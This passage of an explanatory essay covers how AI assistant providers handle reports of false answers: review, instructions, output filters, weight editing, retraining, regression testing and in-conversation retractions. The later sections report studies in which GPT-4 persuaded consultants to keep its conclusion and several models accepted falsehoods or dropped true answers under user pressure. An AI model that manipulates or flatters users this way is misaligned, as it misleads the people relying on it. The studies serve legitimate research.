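The second step lets a company act before it is sure, because withholding an answer usually does less harm than leaving a false one in place. Suppose losing an appeal is 100 times as bad as having to look up the deadline on the court's website. Withholding the deadline is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is false exceeds about 1%. Telling past users that the deadline was wrong requires much stronger evidence, since a mistaken correction would itself be a repeated error. A complaint alone should not be enough to block a statement, because anyone could then silence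 the assistant on any subject.

### Disputed claims and unwelcome facts

Some reports concern questions that the evidence doesn't settle. If two economists object to opposite halves of an answer about rent control, staff should check whether the answer presents one side as established. If it does, they should rewrite it to describe the disagreement, without deciding which economist is right. However, an objection alone doesn't show that a question is disputed. A landlord who insists that tenants have only seven days to appeal must cite a rule that sets that deadline.

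Disputes about people are harder because the relevant facts are often private. OpenAI says it judges accuracy on the information a person sends with a request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". This keeps the work manageable, but people without documents may be unable to prove an honest claim, and others can send a misleading selection. For a claim about a conviction, staff can at least look for the court's decision and any later appeal themselves.

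Other requests concern true statements. For example, a builder with a recent fraud conviction may ask a provider to stop its chatbot from mentioning the conviction, and may call this a correction. Staff should first check that the statement isn't misleading by omission. If a court has overturned the conviction, "he was convicted of fraud" is still literally true, but the company should add the outcome. Privacy law may give the builder a claim even though the statement is true. OpenAI weighs such requests by factors that include a person's role in public life, the age of the information and the public interest in criminal convictions. A company should decide these requests separately from error reports, under different rules, and should never record the result as a corrected error.

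Organised groups can abuse a reporting channel too. The number of complaints about a statement is not evidence that it is false, because they may come from many people who dislike it or from one person using a script. Staff should ignore the number and judge the best evidence submitted. Reports about websites need the same care, because a campaign could use them to get a critical newspaper filtered out of a chatbot's sources. Requiring proof of identity stops people from making requests in someone else's name, but not from lying about themselves. It is unnecessary for reports about facts such as a deadline or a dose, which are the same whoever reports them. Publishing the number of requests received, granted and refused, with the reasons, would help outsiders notice if a company had begun to give in to pressure.

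### Who should judge

A provider that rules on reports about its own product has an incentive to reject them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes outside institutions that would evaluate AI systems before and after release. Their standard would be the "negligent falsehood", roughly a statement that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. It doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. An assistant that gives a deadline of 30 days when the court's website lists 15 would probably fail the test. One that gives the old deadline an hour after an unannounced rule change might pass, although its users would need a correction just as much. The standard is therefore better suited to assigning blame than to deciding which errors to correct.

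The main objection to such a body is that a government, a political party or the AI companies themselves might gain control of it and have true statements ruled false. Every chatbot under its authority would then repeat the approved version in millions of private conversations. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that this could lead to censorship and propaganda.

One reply is to limit the body to questions that public records or overwhelming evidence can settle, and let systems describe the dispute on everything else. That would cover the appeal deadline and the fraud accusation. But somebody must decide which questions are settled, and a captured body would start by widening that list. Another reply is to have several bodies that publish their evidence and hear appeals, so that outsiders can expose a bad ruling. This works only if companies can't choose the most lenient body. Supporters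 can also point out that the present arrangement isn't neutral, because companies already make these decisions in private and seldom explain them. Full Fact notes that no independent, public-interest mechanism exists for evaluating AI services, and is developing its own test.

The capture objection rules out a single authority that dictates what chatbots must say. It is much weaker against a body that hears appeals when a company rejects people's reports, and that can demand the company's reasons and publish its own finding. Such a body would be too slow to make the first decision on an urgent error. In the month it might take to rule on the error about the appeal deadline, the assistant would give another 10,000 false answers.

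## Changing what the system says and testing the change

The quickest ways to stop a false answer are to change the pages the model reads, the instructions it receives or the filter on its output. Changing the model's weights is slower. It can correct the answer in every product that uses the model, but it can also damage answers that were right.

### Correcting what the model reads

When the wrong deadline comes from a leaflet on the web, the leaflet's owner can correct it in minutes, but the assistant may keep using an old copy until its search index, the store of documents it retrieves from, is updated with the corrected page. Copies on other sites stay wrong. A deployer has more control over its own index, so the tenants' charity can delete the leaflet and add the court's page in an afternoon. But if the leaflet was also the only document about filling in the appeal form, the model will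 answer questions about the form from its weights.

Adding a correct page often fails to fix a system's answers if the wrong page is still there. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) set up searches that always returned one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. An unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered only 59.2% of the questions correctly. Real searches seldom return documents that conflict this much.

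Larger models aren't necessarily better at identifying the current version of a document when the versions have no dates or labels. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) showed five models 59 pairs of passages from EU law, each with an original and an officially corrected version, and asked which applied. The models chose the corrected version 53.4% of the time, little better than chance, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99–100% of the time, but the smallest model did so only 65% of the time.

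The task was easy because the labels nearly revealed the answer. A deployer can make it just as easy by storing a date and a note such as "replaces the 2023 leaflet" with each document. This is useful when both versions must stay in the index, for instance because the old deadline still applies to older decisions.

### Instructions and disclaimers

A model applies a new fact to related questions better when the fact is stated in the operator instructions than when it is edited into the weights. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 5,000 edits in which methods that altered the weights averaged under 50% on facts connected to the edited one. Methods that stated the new fact in the prompt did better. Tenants often ask about connected facts. For example, someone whose decision came on 1 March wants to know that 16 March is the last day.

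An instruction can also make answers to other questions wrong. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) notes that facts supplied with a question can interfere with answers that should stay the same, although supplying them does not permanently change the model. If the charity writes only that "appeals have a 15-day deadline", a tenant with another kind of appeal, whose deadline is 30 days, will get a new false answer. A safer instruction names the appeal procedure it covers and tells the model to link to the court's page for any other appeal, though it still protects only the charity's users.

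A disclaimer is weaker still, because it warns users without correcting the answer. New York City's chatbot for explaining city rules to business owners told them that they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. After THE CITY, a local newsroom, helped expose this in March 2024, officials added a warning to the chatbot's page that its answers might be inaccurate and should not be used as legal or professional advice. The chatbot was still giving false answers the following week. When a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, presumably because nobody had put the warning in its instructions.

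The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officials later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable in 2025. Mayor Mamdani called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

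### Filtering the output

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot broke off whenever certain names came up. An account in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. TechSpot connects the names to earlier false statements by ChatGPT. The chatbot had said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. It had also linked Jonathan Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

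The filter blocked these accusations, along with everything else about the two men. 404 Media found that typing a listed name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message. Because the filter matched only names, it also affected other people who shared them. David Faber was on the list, so any other David Faber who pasted in his own CV would have got an error. Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only ChatGPT's consumer apps, so it did not cover developers' products.

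A filter for the deadline would have similar trouble. Blocking "30 days" also blocks true answers about other time limits, and it misses "about a month". A second model that checks the meaning of each answer does better but still makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 95% of false answers and wrongly blocks 2% of true ones. If 10,000 of the 40,000 answers a month are false, 500 false answers still get through and the filter blocks 600 true ones. That is acceptable as a first-day measure if users see a link to the court's page instead of an error when an answer is blocked.

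### Editing the weights

Model editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact. The best-known early method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector. Meng and colleagues first looked for the vectors that matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early model, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded all its vectors. They then added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model tended to lose the answer, and ran the noisy version again with a single vector restored to its recorded value. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that vector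 had helped carry the fact. Across 1,000 facts, an important group of these vectors lay in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name.

ROME treats a matrix of weights in one of those layers, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a key, a vector that identifies the subject, gives a value, a vector that carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

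1. **Find the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random openings followed by "Space Needle", and average the resulting vectors. Call the average k\*.
2. **Find the value.** Search for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, while barely changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. **Change the matrix.** Replace W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

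The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is estimated from Wikipedia. The edit works because multiplying the new matrix by the key gives Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when the two subjects have little in common. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

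Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the question. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more likely than the false one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer cut that figure to 40.4%.

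"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not a practical method for large-scale training. ROME edits facts in only one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. The paper also did not investigate numerical knowledge. The appeal deadline is a number attached to a legal procedure, with no proper name like "Space Needle" for the edit to target, so ROME might not have fixed it even in 2022.

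### What later tests of editing found

Checking that a new answer is more likely than the old one is a lenient test. Many later studies also fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut it off at the length of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited in the right answers to questions that models had got wrong, then let the models respond freely. Average success for one model was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. Some edited models gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One output put the end of April Fools' Day at noon on April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The editing method ROME succeeded on 58.5% of the original questions and 41.1% of their paraphrases.

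*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods on negated questions. After models were edited to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of plain questions and 69.4% of negated ones on one test set. The mistake was rare on another of the four test sets, so its frequency depends on the material.

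The same weakness appeared when Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, the model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but answered the true-or-false question correctly only 37.3% of the time. A tenant who asks "Is it true that I have 15 days?" could therefore get a wrong answer from a model that passes the usual test.

Edits can also fail when the language or context changes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that an edit made in one language may have little effect in another, or may push the model in a different direction from the one that language needs. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports inconsistencies between Chinese and English after editing. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) finds that earlier conversation often makes an edited model return to its original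 answer, and *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports similar reversals with carefully written prompts.

These reversals suggest that an edit hides the old fact without deleting it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tested this by training a prompt-based signal to steer an edited model towards its former answer. Across three models and five editing methods, the signal recovered 80% of the old facts in edits not used in its training. Few tenants will come across such a signal, but it shows that the falsehood can remain in the model after a successful edit.

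A provider that corrects errors regularly will make many edits, and the damage from them can accumulate. In Yang and colleagues' test, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits, partly because new edits disrupted earlier ones. Even a single edit can damage a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used the editing method ROME to change a model's location for China to Antarctica, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 50-fold.

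Newer methods are much more stable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices. Protecting those directions largely preserved the abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editing methods that rescale each change using running averages from all previous changes. Early edits helped later ones succeed, but performance collapsed when the rescaling was removed. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only a separate memory for short word sequences, and the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.

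But general scores can miss damage that matters to an assistant with retrieval. In one of Anand's experiments, 1,000 light edits left a model's score on a standard multiple-choice exam unchanged at 62.75%, while its accuracy with the three conflicting documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. A provider that edits a thousand facts could therefore make it harder for the charity to correct another fact by adding a page. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested, the exam score fell to the level of guessing while the edits still appeared 100% successful. He did not test the newest methods, which may avoid this damage.

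Most of these experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, far smaller than the models behind leading assistants. Even so, editing is a poor choice for an urgent error because an instruction is quicker, carries over better to related questions, and is easy to remove if it causes trouble.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of new examples. It takes longer than an edit because someone has to write the examples, but it can teach the model more than a single sentence. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts* compared training on background stories that explain a new fact with training on the fact alone. Models trained on the fact alone did clearly worse, especially when they had to apply it elsewhere. For the appeal deadline, a provider should therefore write varied examples in which people receive decisions, count the days and file on time.

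It should not write warnings about the old deadline, because a model can learn a false claim from text that says the claim is false. AI Directory summarises a 2026 preprint on what its researchers call "negation neglect". They invented six plainly untrue claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and had AI systems write realistic documents that repeated them. Models fine-tuned on the documents were much more likely to treat the claims as true. When the researchers added notices that everything in the document was false, and sentence-by-sentence instructions not to accept the claims, the models still repeated the claims in most tests. Putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", reduced the problem a lot.

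Liu and colleagues found something similar with editing. They used MEMIT to insert denials such as "Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English" into Llama 3, which then gave the denied answer (here, "English") in about four out of five cases on the same test set. In both experiments, the models learned the association between two terms more readily than the denial. A training example that says "Warning: the following is false. The deadline is 30 days" could therefore strengthen the error. "The deadline is 15 days, not 30" is better, and examples that never mention 30 are probably safest.

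### Retraining

The slowest repair is to train a new model on corrected text. Liu and colleagues call retraining "prohibitively expensive" as a way to update knowledge, so in practice providers leave corrections for the next version they already planned to train. People who have downloaded an open model keep the old weights. The new version may also repeat the falsehood, because official corrections often fail to reach the training data.

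The European Union corrects mistakes in its laws by publishing a corrigendum, a separate notice that leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia searched EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, for 2,082 passages where a search could distinguish the wrong version from the corrected one. The dataset still contained the wrong version in 1,989 cases (95.5%). In one example, the French text of a directive says that employers must keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two.

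Many corrections were trivial. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding changes of scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20. At least 124 of 1,764 errors also appeared in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages for training AI models, and 113 of those were on sites outside the EU institutions, which an EU correction would not change. The study found the same problem with internet standards and retracted scientific papers.

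Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction, without giving them any documents. Of 295 answers, 127 committed to one version, and 57 of those (45%) were wrong. Only one answer was a form of "I don't know." The larger models did not do visibly better.

The study doesn't show that the dataset caused these answers. A model trained on legal text that included the dataset was no more likely to prefer the wrong versions than the model it came from. There are other reasons for caution:

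- One AI model, Claude, made all the readings and judgments. A law student checked only some examples, and two other AI systems replaced a planned review by a lawyer.
- Six of the study's control checks failed. One concerned the search rule behind the 95.5% figure, which Gracia changed after seeing the failures. The new rule then passed a fresh check on 30 cases out of 30.
- Gracia co-founded Loxyn, a company that develops the measuring instrument he used and sells to the same market, since it also makes knowledge tools for businesses.

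The dataset figure is the most reliable, because it comes largely from comparing texts and Gracia published his data. The 45% figure is much less certain, with a plausible range of 31% to 60%.

Gracia recommends linking each document in a training set to its correction, so that whoever builds the set can drop, replace or flag the faulty text. The work on negation neglect is a reason to drop or replace the text rather than flag it, because warnings in training text mostly failed. A label did help larger models when it was in the prompt.

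### Designing the test

Any of these repairs can correct the answer to the reported question without correcting the answers to others. A regression test is a stored set of questions that staff run on each new version to see whether an old error has returned. It should include the question that led to the complaint and many that nobody has complained about yet.

In the New York audit, small changes to a question could alter the chatbot's answer. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed answers. When the auditors asked the same question about business rubbish twice, the chatbot refused the first time and answered fully the second.

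| What to vary | Example for the appeal deadline | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How long have I got to appeal?", with typing errors and odd word order | The repair works only for the reported question |
| Form of question | "Is it true that I have 30 days?" | An edited model repeats an answer without applying it, as Liu and colleagues found |
| Connected facts | "My decision came on 1 March. What is my last day?" | The model states the new deadline but still calculates with the old one |
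| Similar cases | Another kind of appeal, whose limit really is 30 days | The repair has created a new error |
| Language | The same questions in each language that users write in | The correction works in one language only |
| Earlier conversation | The question after ten messages about rent arrears | The model returns to its old answer |
| Web search | The same questions with search on and off | A good page hides an error in the weights, or a bad page brings it back |
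| Access | The provider's app, the developer interface and the charity's own product | A filter or instruction protects only some users |

Staff should also test the system on some general questions and a few with conflicting documents, because Anand's results and those on successive edits show that a repair can worsen answers on unrelated subjects.

Operators need to decide how to score the test before running it. New York's technology office claimed that its chatbot was over 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts it recorded, not the number of questions people asked. Using questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office also left out answers it had classed as having "Room for Improvement". When the auditors recommended structured testing for flaws, the office replied that it already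 did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. A fair score counts every question asked and reports false answers, correct answers and refusals separately. Otherwise an operator can raise its accuracy score by making the system refuse more questions.

### How many correct answers are enough

Suppose staff put 300 questions to the repaired assistant, and all 300 answers are right. The error may still be there. If the true share of false answers is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

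(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 test answers are correct, that rules out an error rate above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A 1% rate would still mean about 400 false answers a month. When a test finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Correct answers without a single error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | False answers a month still possible |
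|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 1,950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 40 |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true number could be zero. If one of the 300 answers is false, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or about 630 false answers a month. Staff shouldn't keep rerunning the test until it finds no false answers and then report only that run. If the true error rate is 1%, a 300-question test has about a 5% chance of finding none each time, so someone who keeps rerunning it will eventually get that result.

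Software can ask 3,000 questions overnight, but showing that the system now gives fewer than one false answer a month would take as many questions as it normally receives in three months. Because this error can make people lose their right to appeal, the charity should keep showing the court's page beside the answer even after a test finds no false answers.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real questions. Asking one question 300 times tests only one wording. Suppose 5% of users word their question in a way that always produces the old deadline, which would mean 2,000 false answers a month. If staff try 30 wordings ten times each, they have a 21% chance of missing every such wording, but the chance is close to zero if they try 300 different wordings once each. The range for Gracia's 45% widened for the same reason, from 36%–54% when he treated all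 the answers as independent to 31%–60% once he allowed for five models having answered the same questions. The best source of varied wordings is real questions from the logs, with personal details removed.

Staff should repeat the test whenever anyone changes the model, the instructions, the filter or the index. Some runs should leave out the instruction that supplies the correct deadline. If the error returns without it, the weights are still wrong, and the charity must keep the instruction. The provider should ask each new model the same questions before release, since edits and fine-tuning on an old version don't automatically carry over to a newly trained one.

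The expected answers need checking as well. If the court changes the limit to 20 days and nobody updates the test, the test will fail correct answers and pass outdated ones. Each stored question should carry a link to the rule, the date someone last checked the expected answer and the name of the person who must check it next.

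## How a chatbot should withdraw a statement in conversation

A repair changes the answers an assistant gives from then on, but the old deadline stays in every conversation where the assistant has already stated it. Suppose the assistant tells a tenant that the limit is 30 days when it is actually 15, and ten minutes later she writes that her neighbour thinks it is 15. The assistant can withdraw its statement while she is still reading, and it should do so rather than defend the 30 days. But if it has correctly told another tenant 15 days and he objects that it must be 30, it should keep its answer.

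### Defending false answers and abandoning true ones

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group staff who tried to check the work of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the consultants had to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of arguments.

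*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), an article in Harvard Business Review, gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 are apparently the ones who tried to check the answers. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model is old and that the task may have no correct answer, in which case it is reasonable for the chatbot to defend its recommendation. The study is better evidence that a chatbot can apologise without changing its claim than that chatbots usually defend falsehoods.

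*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested models on their own wrong answers. The models could retract these answers but seldom did. The paper also showed, by altering the models' internal states, that a model tends not to retract an answer it internally represents as true. Models probably represent a falsehood learned from many web pages as true, so they are unlikely to withdraw it without outside evidence.

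Researchers use the term sycophancy for the opposite habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films. In a separate conversation, each model judged which statements were true. The researchers then posed as a user and described the model's own two falsehoods as favourite scenes. DeepSeek's model accepted them 64.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5 and 11.2% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 rarely did. The models seem to have earlier judged most of the falsehoods they accepted to be false. DeepSeek's model had invented a failed escape in a laundry truck for *The Shawshank Redemption*, and when the user praised the scene, the model called it "a gut-wrenching, underrated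 moment".

GPT-5 agreed with users more often when they insisted. Asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference", it confirmed that there was one in 46.1% of films, and in 67.9% after the user repeated the claim. Dutta and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the films mention Hitler. Their main test had no answer key, so some of the supposed falsehoods may have been true. One of the researchers writes in The Laconia Daily Sun that the study was accepted at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and that it is still unclear why some models resist false claims better than others.

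*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a finding that models are overconfident in their first answer yet overreact when contradicted. It also cites a 2024 result that models reversed about 46% of their answers when users asked "are you sure?" Suppose 400 tenants put that question to the unrepaired appeals assistant, which has given 100 of them the wrong deadline. If it reverses 46% of both its true and its false answers, it withdraws 46 false answers and 138 true ones.

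Challenging an assistant's answers improves their overall accuracy only if the assistant corrects more false answers than it abandons true ones. If a quarter of its answers are false, it must correct false answers at more than three times the rate at which it abandons true ones. Once a repair has cut the false share to 1%, the correction rate must be more than 99 times the abandonment rate. At that point, even an assistant that corrected every false answer would become less accurate overall if it abandoned 2% of its true ones.

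Recent studies disagree about how well models correct themselves when challenged. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without evidence made models drop correct answers, while neither challenging them nor asking again repaired wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the outcome depends on the length of the reply. When a model did not have enough room to finish reasoning, caving in and self-correction rose and fell together, so suppressing one suppressed the other. With enough room, they no longer moved together, and self-correction became the larger effect.

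The assistant's safest course is to consult a source. When a tenant disputes a figure because a neighbour gave a different one, the assistant should fetch the court's page and check both figures against it. The neighbour's opinion is reason enough to check, but the assistant should rely only on the court's rule to decide which figure is right, however often the tenant repeats the objection.

Staff can test for both failures by adding pairs of conversations to the regression test. In one, the assistant has said 30 days and the user objects that it is 15. In the other, the assistant has said 15 days and the user objects that it is 30. The assistant should end both with 15 days. *Room to Reconsider* recommends allowing full-length replies and reporting the two rates side by side. Staff should score the final claim and ignore apologies, since a chatbot can apologise and still hold its position,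 as GPT-4 did with the consultants.

### Corrections that readers miss

A chatbot can disagree with a falsehood so gently that the reader doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements adapted from exam questions in five languages. In most prompts the user took the statement for granted and asked for something else, such as search terms for an exam or papers for a professor's research. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to these prompts. They mixed pushback with agreement in 29.4% of the replies, and most models tended to put the agreement first. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. One reply described a user's statement as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

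The researchers then had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Each participant saw only one kind of reply: a plain refutation, indirect pushback, agreement followed by indirect pushback, or agreement alone. Among English and German speakers, only the plain refutation reliably reduced belief. After reading it, they still marked the statements as inaccurate in only 46.7% (English) and 43.8% (German) of ratings, compared with under 29% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the other groups, so language may not explain the difference.

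These falsehoods came from the user, not the chatbot, and the participants were choosing search terms on difficult academic subjects. A tenant worried about her own appeal would probably read more carefully. But if a plain refutation in a long reply fails half the time, a withdrawal should be short and come at the start of the reply.

The researchers also tried starting each reply with the words "Wait a minute". This made models push back more often, sometimes as often as when a user asked directly whether the statement was true. It also made them object to some true statements, so any such change needs testing on both true and false statements.

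### How people react to a chatbot that corrects itself

People seem to think better of a chatbot that corrects its own error than of one corrected by another source. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, one group got a correction from Drew, another from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page. Participants rated their belief in the myth before and after the correction, and rated Drew at the end, all on seven-point scales.

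| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in trust and expertise ratings were statistically significant, but the differences in belief were not. The published statistics imply that Sen and Lee analysed about 102 people, not 120. They did not compare these ratings with ratings from before the error, so the experiment shows that people trusted Drew more after self-correction than after the alternatives, but not that they trusted Drew as much as before the error.

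The extra trust in Drew had little basis, because the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction, and Drew had not detected anything. Yet one participant concluded that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another said that self-correction made Drew seem more honest. In the group that Drew corrected, people who had told it more about themselves also changed their beliefs more. Sen and Lee suggest building rapport before an error occurs, but this is risky for an assistant that gives legal deadlines, because the same rapport could make the original falsehood more convincing. One participant said that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant".

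A company can still use the main result, which is that a correction from the assistant changed beliefs about as much as the other two did. The assistant's correction also reaches people where they read the falsehood.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared kinds of apology. In a preregistered study, which means that they published their plan before collecting data, 162 people read short exchanges between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, invented a research paper, or suggested nursing and teaching to a girl who liked problem-solving. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies:

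- The rote apology was just "I'm sorry".
- The explanatory one added a cause, such as a time-zone mix-up.
- The empathic one mentioned the trouble the error might have caused.

The correction that followed was the same each time.

When the error was a wrong booking time, the case closest to a wrong deadline, participants clearly preferred the explanation. They preferred empathy when the error was biased career advice, and had no statistically clear preference when it was an invented paper. Just over half of the reasons people gave for choosing an explanation were about being told what had gone wrong. When people rejected an explanation, 12.4% complained of excuses or shifted blame. People liked the rote apology mainly because it was brief.

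The study measured which apology people liked, not whether it was true or whether the chatbot became more reliable. Every correction in the study was right, and Alice accepted each one. In real conversations, Axios notes, a chatbot often follows an admission of error with another error. In the explanatory apology for the invented paper, the chatbot said that it answers from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification". It then recommended another paper without saying that anyone had checked it, so a careful reader should have trusted the second reference no more than the first.

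A chatbot usually doesn't know why it made a mistake, so if companies train chatbots to give the explanations people prefer, many of those explanations will be invented. Apologies may also keep people using a chatbot. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued use, while statements of what the system could not do predicted less use. A company that judges its chatbot's wording by continued use could therefore end up with a chatbot that apologises often and rarely admits its limits.

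### Whether a chatbot's apology is empty

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot cannot really apologise. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's description of a full apology, in which the speaker acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, feels regret and commits to reform. Chatbots fall far short of this, but so do many human apologies, so the comparison alone doesn't settle the matter. The rest of the argument has four premises:

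1. Apologising is something a speaker does, like a judge giving a verdict. Saying the words is not enough without the right abilities and standing.
2. An apology requires beliefs about oneself, such as "I did wrong". A chatbot produces first-person sentences because its training text is full of them, and echoing such sentences doesn't create such beliefs.
3. An apology repairs a relationship between parties who can hold each other to account. The speaker must be able to decide to act differently. If a chatbot does better next time, that isn't because it made a decision when it apologised.
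4. Pretending that the chatbot has apologised doesn't help, because the pretence tells users nothing about the world outside the chatbot.

They conclude that a chatbot's apology is worth no more than the recording that apologises to callers on hold.

Some philosophers dispute the second premise because they think language models have states resembling beliefs. Part of the case for the third is also out of date, since Magnus and colleagues point to chatbots that forget each conversation, and many assistants now have memory. But memory alone doesn't make a chatbot accountable for its errors. A tenant who loses her appeal can demand compensation from the charity but not from its chatbot.

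Even if the whole argument is right, a chatbot can still usefully withdraw a statement. The fourth premise depends on a contrast with assertions. If a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, the directions work even if neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that people can treat a chatbot's factual statements the same way. For example, a tenant who is told "The deadline is 15 days, not 30" can check the statement and act on it, whether or not the chatbot regrets anything.

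This reply works only if the chatbot withdraws statements because they are false. Magnus and colleagues criticise chatbots for apologising whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. If a chatbot also withdraws its answers whenever a user complains, users learn no more from the withdrawals than from the apologies.

When an error has done serious harm, the apology should come from someone who can take responsibility. If the tenant has already missed her deadline, the assistant should tell her the correct date and give her the name and number of a person at the charity who can apologise and help her ask the court for more time.

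### What the assistant should write

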